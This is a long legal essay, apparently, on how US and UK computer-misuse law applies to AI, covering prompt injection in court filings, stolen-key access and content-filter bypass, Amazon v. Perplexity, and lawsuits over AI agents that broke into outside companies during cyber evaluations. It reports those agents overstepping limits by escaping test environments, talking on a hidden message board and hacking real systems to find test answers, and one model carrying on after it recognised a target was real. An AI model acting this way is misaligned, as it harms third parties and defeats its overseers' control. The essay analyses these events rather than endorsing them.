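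*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". At least one judge has punished prompt injection under other rules. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man without a lawyer filed motions in a Connecticut court that contained white-on-white instructions for any AI reviewing them to agree with him. The judge noticed the unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the decision of 6 August 2026 as apparently the first in the US to sanction such an attack on a court. The judge called the conduct "serious litigation abuse" and banned the man from filing electronically (Paganini, 2026, *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*).

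Bush and Gray put "hacking" in their title, but the judge relied on rules that require litigants to file in good faith. Under those rules it did not matter whether the man had accessed or damaged a computer, or whether any AI had read the text.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI for illegal access, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully. The order mainly concerns AI as the attacker's tool, but a prosecutor might argue that the stranger "employed" the wholesaler's assistant. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was unlawful under the existing statute.

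### Stolen credentials and Storm-2139

The case is much easier when someone uses another person's credentials to reach a model, because authentication is the clearest kind of gate. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over this kind of access. In July 2024 it discovered that people were using its customers' API keys, which work like passwords for software, to generate prohibited images through its Azure cloud service. Some were sexual depictions of celebrities. Microsoft alleges that the group stole the keys, built tools that used them and sold access to others.

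Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes this as a "hacking-as-a-service scheme". The label matches the CFAA claim, which rests on the service being closed to the public and requiring users to authenticate as licensed customers. Microsoft's hacking claim includes three users who, according to Microsoft, got in unlawfully but do not appear to have generated anything that broke its terms, so the claim does not depend on what anyone asked the model to draw.

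The group also bypassed Microsoft's content filters, which is closer to jailbreaking. Microsoft raised this specifically under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It argued that the filtering software was itself such a work. Microsoft may still think the CFAA covers jailbreaks, but it did not need to test that question because it could base its CFAA claim on the stolen keys.

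Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four defendants in February 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let the company seize a website central to the operation. The court issued these orders while the defendants were still unidentified, so they carry little weight on what counts as hacking an AI service.

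### OpenAI's accusation against the New York Times

OpenAI used the word much more loosely in February 2024, when it asked a federal court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The newspaper had attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, and that the newspaper had exploited a "bug" with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use.

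Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. Such a claim would have been weak because repeated prompting does not bypass an access restriction, and *Van Buren* makes it difficult to base a CFAA claim on a breach of terms. By calling the weakness in ChatGPT a bug that it had promised to address, OpenAI also admitted that its product had a fault.

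The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the newspaper said in a March 2024 court filing that it had simply prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles. In the same filing, it complained that OpenAI was treating the detection of OpenAI's own "theft" as wrongdoing.

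The dispute over how hard it was to extract articles from ChatGPT was relevant to one of the Times's claims, that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by ChatGPT's users. If only a determined attacker could extract the articles, ordinary users were probably not infringing much. But the court could examine how people use ChatGPT without deciding whether the Times had hacked anything.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let that claim go ahead. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as relying on the newspaper's "more than 100 pages of examples" and its allegations of widely publicised infringement by users. The material OpenAI had attributed to hacking therefore helped the Times. Stein did not have to decide how abnormal the prompts were, because a judge at that stage generally assumes the facts alleged in a complaint are true.

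The claim later failed for another reason. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* undercut the theory that OpenAI was liable for materially contributing to its users' infringement, and the news organisations agreed to drop the claim. Stein dismissed it permanently (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

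## Who is the hacker when an AI agent gets into someone else's computer?

When an AI agent enters someone else's computer, it is harder to identify the person who did it than when a shoplifter wears misleading make-up or a customer writes a clever prompt. The user may state only a goal and leave the agent to find the steps, the developer's servers may supply those steps, and sometimes nobody asked for the entry. To prove the CFAA's access offence, a prosecutor must show that a particular person accessed the computer and did so intentionally.

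### An agent that follows its user's orders

The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider this question, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for users. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet came out that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant an identifying tag that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute.

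In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The judge thought the question was close, as another law firm, WSGR, notes, but reasoned that customers could not authorise Perplexity's access on Amazon's behalf. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026.

The appeal depended on how a request gets from Comet to Amazon. When a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle, Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, fetches the page from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends Amazon the next request, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

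The court found that Perplexity did not communicate with Amazon's servers directly. It then considered whether Perplexity accessed them through the Assistant. Following *Van Buren*, it took access to mean entering a computer system or part of one, and held that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not amount to entry. The user entered, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not have accessed Amazon in its own right, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and that word covers only people and organisations. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it was.

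The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to the CFAA even when a company sues under it, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity had broken the law by accessing Amazon's computers, its users might be criminals for helping. The California claim also failed. California defines access more broadly, but its statute still applies only to a person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

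Perplexity told the court that the Assistant was like Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court did not choose between these comparisons. Calling the Assistant a tool settled whether software could be the "whoever" in the statute, but it could not settle whose tool the Assistant was, since the user and Perplexity's servers were both giving it instructions.

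The route taken by the requests cannot fully explain the outcome of the case, although Ropes & Gray concludes that it was decisive. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to attack a bank never contacts the bank directly either, and nobody would call the laptop's owner the hacker. Comet's users, by contrast, had chosen to visit Amazon and had asked for the Assistant's help. This difference also matters to the wholesaler whose email assistant leaked its customer records. The stranger who planted the hidden instructions, like Perplexity, only sent instructions and received data, and would no doubt cite *Amazon v. Perplexity* in defence, but nobody at the wholesaler had asked for the stranger's help.

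Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that brought together people's social media accounts, and users voluntarily gave it their Facebook credentials. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent, and that continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. Amazon had also sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter.

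The court found two differences from the 2016 Power decision. Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The 2016 decision had also focused on authorisation and assumed that Power had accessed Facebook. The judges compared Comet with a browser extension from a 2022 case, which had passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but the maker's servers did not contact the website in either case.

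The judges decided only what "access" means in the two statutes, and only for the Assistant as described in the evidence. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Amazon can still sue in tort and regulate its customers through its terms of service. Cooley adds that the result might differ for a developer with more control over its agent, or one whose servers contacted the website directly. The appeal concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial with better evidence.

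Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, doubts the decision will be easy to apply. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. He expects courts to look closely at this kind of help and thinks a provider that crosses some "currently invisible line" will count as the one acting.

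Goldman also asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. Customers who send an agent into their own accounts should be fairly safe because their password authorises access, although Amazon could argue that its technical blocks had ended that authorisation for anyone using Comet. A student might ask an agent to find a free copy of a textbook, and the agent might get one by guessing a librarian's password. If the person who sets the task is the one who accesses the computer, the student has accessed the library's system without authorisation, but is protected because the CFAA requires that the person do so "intentionally".

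### Agents that nobody told to break in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure the most they could do. It relied instead on an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

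OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out of this environment and searched other companies' systems for the answers. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An internal research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

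The agents had reached the internet by 8 July. They found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, on 10 July and entered the company's production systems the next day. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained more credentials and some private data. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, counted more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company had told law enforcement.

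OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after its agents had broken into one of its own research clusters. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced this the next day. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

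OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs had led to break-ins at three outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to break into fictional targets and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments.

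In the most serious case, which involved four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. It went on to publish a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

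The companies chose different labels for these events. Hugging Face described an intrusion and an attacker before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first announcement, but by late August it attributed the event to misaligned behaviour by the models. Anthropic considered its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and set-up around a model.

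The CFAA's access offence does not require malice, so the chief executive's generous remark does not clear OpenAI. Anthropic's description is more useful as a defence, because nobody intends an operational failure. But a court would want evidence of what the staff knew, whatever the company called the failure.

### Can recklessness take the place of intent?

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that a developer might be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company may have been reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and left it with even restricted internet access.

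Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and the evidence that OpenAI was reckless is stronger now than when Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August. OpenAI has since disclosed that in late May one of its teams saw agents gaining forbidden internet access and communicating through an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff fixed the immediate problems and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or grasp how significant the agents' communication was.

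The disabled safeguards are weaker evidence. Anthropic also ran its tests without the protections it puts on its public models, because these tests are supposed to measure what a model can do without them. Both companies relied on isolation to keep other people safe. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down the risk assessment behind each such decision, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. Such a record would help a careful company, but it would also show which risks a careless one had known about.

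The main difficulty for the theory is that section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies recklessness only to the damage, while the access must still be intentional. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity and carelessly crashes it commits this offence. A company whose AI agent escapes a test and gets into the same network was careless about the access itself, which the provision does not cover.

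Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. Morris wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied much faster than expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. At trial and on appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove that he intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It held that the statute as it then stood required intent only for the access.

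*Morris* would help a prosecutor up to a point, because it shows that people can access computers by releasing a program that acts without further direction, even if they didn't choose the particular machines. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from them.

The second case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), arose from a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. Porsche had meant to send the update, though not to harm the car. The ruling came at an early stage, before the owner had to prove anything. In both cases, the defendant deliberately accessed someone else's machine but did not expect the result. OpenAI, by contrast, did not expect its agents to reach Hugging Face at all.

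A prosecutor who cannot prove actual knowledge could try to rely on the doctrine of wilful blindness. Courts may treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This might work against an engineer who realised that the agents were probably attacking outside companies and chose not to open the logs. If OpenAI's account is accurate, what happened was less serious. One team knew that agents had reached the internet, but that does not mean it knew they would break into anyone's systems.

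A developer that discovered a break-in and let it continue would be in much more legal trouble, because from then on it would be hard to call the access unintended. It therefore matters when each company found out and what it did next. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it first saw signs of a problem. OpenAI began halting its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, the day of the alert.

The other parts of the offence look easier to prove. Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents had compromised, which suggests the agents had impaired the machines' integrity. The investigation and repairs must have cost more than the $5,000 threshold for a civil claim.

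Cohen and colleagues also think that victims might sue under section 1030(g) on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. That section gives a claim only to people harmed by a violation of the CFAA, so a victim would also have to prove intentional access. It also expressly rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. The label therefore has a direct legal effect, because a victim who can only show that OpenAI designed its agents or its test environment badly has no claim under the CFAA and must turn to ordinary negligence and product liability law.

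### When the developer's own servers make the contact

The Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* the day after Cohen and colleagues published their article. Some of the court's reasoning would count against a developer in OpenAI's position. If an agent is a tool, and only people and organisations can access a computer, OpenAI cannot say that the agents were the ones who broke in. No customer stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face in the way that Comet's users stood between Perplexity and Amazon. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents on its own research infrastructure. The agents did use one account on another service as a relay, but its owner had not asked them to do anything. WSGR advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit, but a company testing its own agents has no user's computer to connect through.

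The same reasoning helps the developer on intent. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and parts of it would be incriminating if a person had written them. One agent, considering the use of a leaked Hugging Face credential, wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A prosecutor would like to attribute that awareness to OpenAI, as courts attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer. But an employee is a person, and if the agent is only a tool, its output is evidence of what the tool did, not of what anyone at OpenAI knew or wanted at the time. The rule of lenity would also favour OpenAI, as would the Ninth Circuit's statement that the CFAA exists to prevent "intentional intrusion".

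Treating the AI agent as a tool therefore makes it easier to prove that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but harder to prove that OpenAI meant to. Since a prosecutor must prove both, this reasoning probably helps the developer overall.

In Anthropic's case, it is less clear even who accessed the computers. The runs took place in or through environments that Irregular had supplied, and in the most serious run Irregular had chosen the fictional company's name. Anthropic had supplied the model and written the prompt. A court could regard either firm, or both, as the agent's user. According to Anthropic, neither firm knew about the open connection, so a prosecutor would have even less evidence of intent than against OpenAI. Anthropic did want Claude to break into a target, but a fictional one built for the purpose.

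Basing liability on control could cause difficulties in later cases. EFF, which filed a brief in the Perplexity appeal, reads the decision as holding that the company's instructions to the Assistant were not the kind of control that amounts to access. Cooley expects greater control by a developer to point towards liability. In the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI's failing was too little control. A court that looked only at control would be harder on a developer that supervised its agents closely than on one that left them unsupervised. It would make more sense to ask who started the agent, for what purpose and on whose machines.

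### The Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has similar limits but draws them differently. A person commits the section 1 offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not intend to access any particular computer. Someone who tells an agent to collect passwords wherever it can find them would therefore be guilty even without knowing whose passwords they were.

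Much of the argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity* also does not arise under section 1. A prosecutor need only show that the defendant made some computer do something with the necessary intent, not that the defendant entered any computer. Starting an agent would surely count as making a computer do something. But a developer that starts a test in what it believes is a sealed environment does not intend to access anyone else's data, and does not know that its agent will.

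Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, and causing an act counts as doing it, which makes it easier to attribute an agent's acts to the people who set it running. However, the defendant must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff knew that they were running a test, which they were entitled to do. On OpenAI's account, they did not know that the agents were acting on Hugging Face's machines. The same knowledge requirement applies to section 3ZA, a more serious offence that Parliament added in 2015 for acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, human welfare or national security.

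| Offence | State of mind about the access or act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional access | None required |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A): damage by transmission | Knowing transmission of code or commands | Intentional damage |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional access | Reckless |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intentional access | None required |
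| Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intends access, knowing it is unauthorised | None required |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intentional or reckless |

Legislators in both countries were willing to punish people for unintended harm if they had knowingly accessed a computer without permission. This made sense when computers rarely broke into other computers unless somebody wanted them to, but it leaves a gap when an agent does so on its own. The agent cannot commit a crime because it is not a person, and a developer who was only careless has not committed one, however bad the damage.

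Legislators could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly let an agent enter other people's computers. Such a law would fit the allegations against OpenAI without stretching the meaning of "intentionally". It would also cover a hobbyist whose home-made agent gets into someone else's computer, and it might discourage companies from running the tests they use to find out how dangerous their models are. The case for a new crime depends partly on how well civil claims and regulators deal with carelessness. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act gives victims no right to sue, so civil claims would have to rely on other law.

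### What prosecutors have done

Executive Order 14409 gives federal prosecutors some encouragement to try the existing law. Section 4 contains an instruction to prioritise cases against people who use AI to gain illegal access or to damage a computer without authorisation. Where the instruction mentions agents, it refers to data that someone obtains unlawfully and then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

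Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced guardrails may face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". This seems overstated, because a president can change prosecutors' priorities but not the elements of a crime, and the order refers only to illegal access. The order's example about agents also fits the Hugging Face incident badly. OpenAI did not send its agents to fetch the data, and the agents sought it to cheat in a test. Cheating in a test is not a crime.

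No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic or their staff over these incidents, or to have announced a decision not to. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, and The Record could not establish whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Prosecutors can go ahead without a victim's support, but it would be awkward to call Hugging Face as a witness in a case about intent after its chief executive publicly said that the accused meant no harm.

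Other officials have put pressure on OpenAI without having to prove a hacking offence. The Alabama Attorney General's press release of 24 August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), announced a subpoena to the company. It refers to the "hacking of Hugging Face" but faults OpenAI for a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". In September a private lawsuit asserted that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit meritless.

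Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) also refers to recklessness, but a jury that agreed with Hawley would still have to find that somebody at OpenAI intended the access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences when their agents hack, but that existing law may offer no clear way to impose them.

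## Does saying that the AI went rogue protect its developer from a lawsuit?

A developer can answer a hacking charge by showing that nobody at the company intended the break-in. This helps less in a civil suit, because many civil claims do not require intent. Saying that the AI went rogue could still help the developer by suggesting that the machine was responsible instead of the company, or that nobody could have expected what happened. A Canadian tribunal and the California legislature have both rejected the first argument. The second can succeed, but only if the facts about what the company knew support it.

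### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a state over the attack.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects to the rogue AI label. It says that news coverage and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" have evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had carried it out. Attorney General Bonta told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading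 and Endangering the Public*).

No court has yet tested the state's allegations. The state mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that it deliberately removed protections it puts on its public models. It also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. A company that ignored the signs knew about them, while one that missed them may only have been careless. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

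OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents in the complaint, including ones at the RubyGems code repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, and one in which agents gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores the company's passwords and keys. But "loss of control" is also a label, and it could cover anything from a serious break-in to an agent briefly exceeding its permissions. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents, so it is hard to judge from the total how serious most of them were.

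### What the state has to prove

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in criminal law. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the statements. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests and did not provide it, the promise was misleading even if the agents' behaviour surprised the staff. OpenAI could reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, or that the safeguards it described were in place but failed.

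The state can also win by showing that a practice was unfair, which courts often decide by weighing the harm against the reasons for the practice. OpenAI could respond that developers test for dangerous abilities partly to protect the public. Under the "unlawful" route, the state relies on a violation of another law. If that law were a hacking statute, the state would have to prove the statute's mental element after all.

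The second claim is public nuisance, which covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. The state must show that OpenAI created, or helped to create, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. It does not need to show that OpenAI wanted to harm anyone, but OpenAI's knowledge of the danger may matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. This may be why the state's lawyers say so often that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Knowing that a test is dangerous still falls far short of intending to enter Hugging Face's computers, which a hacking charge would require.

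Public nuisance looks like the harder claim to win. The agents harmed particular organisations, the attack ended in July, and OpenAI has since changed its safeguards. The state answers that further tests threaten any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them. Some courts have refused to extend the doctrine this far from its origins, including Oklahoma's Supreme Court, which threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021.

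*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control were one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if a judge counted each misleading statement to each user. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, a total that reflected how many misleading communications the company had sent out about its pelvic mesh. OpenAI's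 penalties may therefore depend much more on what it told people than on what its agents did.

### "Misaligned model activity"

In July, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". In its reply to the California suit, it now refers to "misaligned model activity". The company says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with this, including a detailed technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards across its research systems and a framework for disclosing further misalignment. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the state alleges that it obstructed the investigation. OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

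This reply does not contain the word "rogue" or any claim that the agents, rather than the company, were responsible. The word is more common in the press, including in reports about the suit. OpenAI does not appear to have filed a response in court by early December, and it may never make the argument that the state's lawyers attack.

"Misaligned" is more accurate than "rogue", which suggests a servant with motives of its own. "Misaligned" also supports OpenAI's position that nobody wanted the agents to do this. But OpenAI trained the models, so a claimant could argue that misalignment is a flaw in something OpenAI made.

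The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since California has not sued Anthropic over its own models' break-ins. But Bonta is free to sue one company first, and OpenAI's incident was much larger than Anthropic's. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a private suit, filed four days before Bonta's, that seeks to halt advanced AI development at all five companies. Evidence of what other laboratories do could help OpenAI show that it took ordinary care, but a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them at the time.

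OpenAI's two public descriptions also seem to conflict. Calling the incident "unprecedented" suggests that it was hard to foresee, while saying that every major laboratory has identified the challenge suggests the opposite. OpenAI could reasonably say that the problem was known but an attack on this scale was new. That might not help in court, however, because liability usually requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its extent.

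### A victim's negligence claim

Hugging Face or another victim could sue OpenAI, most naturally for negligence. Strict product liability would fit less well because it generally applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the main model involved, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Fifteen states joined that coalition, which told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show they were safe.

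A negligence claim would depend largely on foreseeability. A victim would only have to show that OpenAI should have expected its agents to get out and interfere with other people's computers, not that it could have predicted exactly what they would do. Similarly, the owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but can foresee that it will bite someone if the gate is open. The state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" is therefore compatible with its statement that the models "do not behave predictably", although OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the two conflict.

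The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's disclosures about the warning signs in May and early July. The state also relies on nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, but these prove less because they were about criminals who might use AI to attack someone, not about a test that might escape. According to Boone, the agents used a previously unknown vulnerability, which helps OpenAI because a company cannot fix a flaw that nobody has found. However, OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit flaws, so it would have difficulty arguing that nobody expected them to succeed.

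Even if the harm was foreseeable, the victim would still have to prove carelessness, and might struggle to recover for the type of loss it suffered. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could argue that its compromised servers were damaged property because it had to rebuild them. An organisation whose data the agents only copied would have a weaker claim, whether or not the agents were rogue.

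### Rogue employees and rogue agents

Employers are often liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. A victim who could treat an AI agent as an employee would not need to prove that the developer was careless. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit behind September's private suit, hints at this idea by saying that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did. But the law defines an agent as a person or organisation that acts for another, which excludes programs.

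The closest thing in the law to a defence that someone went rogue is the rule that employers can escape this kind of liability if the employee was pursuing private aims. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable for the leak, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing the company's business.

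The claim that an AI went rogue would not fit OpenAI's agents well, because they broke the rules to do better at the task OpenAI had given them. They resemble a salesman who lies to customers to meet a target, and employers are commonly liable for such lies. If courts extended employers' liability to AI agents, calling the agents rogue would probably not be enough for OpenAI to escape it.

Courts are unlikely to extend an employer's liability for its employees to AI developers without new legislation. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits, but software cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a duty. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as "a tool, not a person" supports this view, although the judges were interpreting hacking statutes. If an agent is a tool, a victim has to show that the company was at fault in how it made or used the tool. A developer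 is therefore better off if courts treat its agent as a tool rather than a rogue employee, at least when the developer can show that it was careful.

### Two rejections of the autonomy defence

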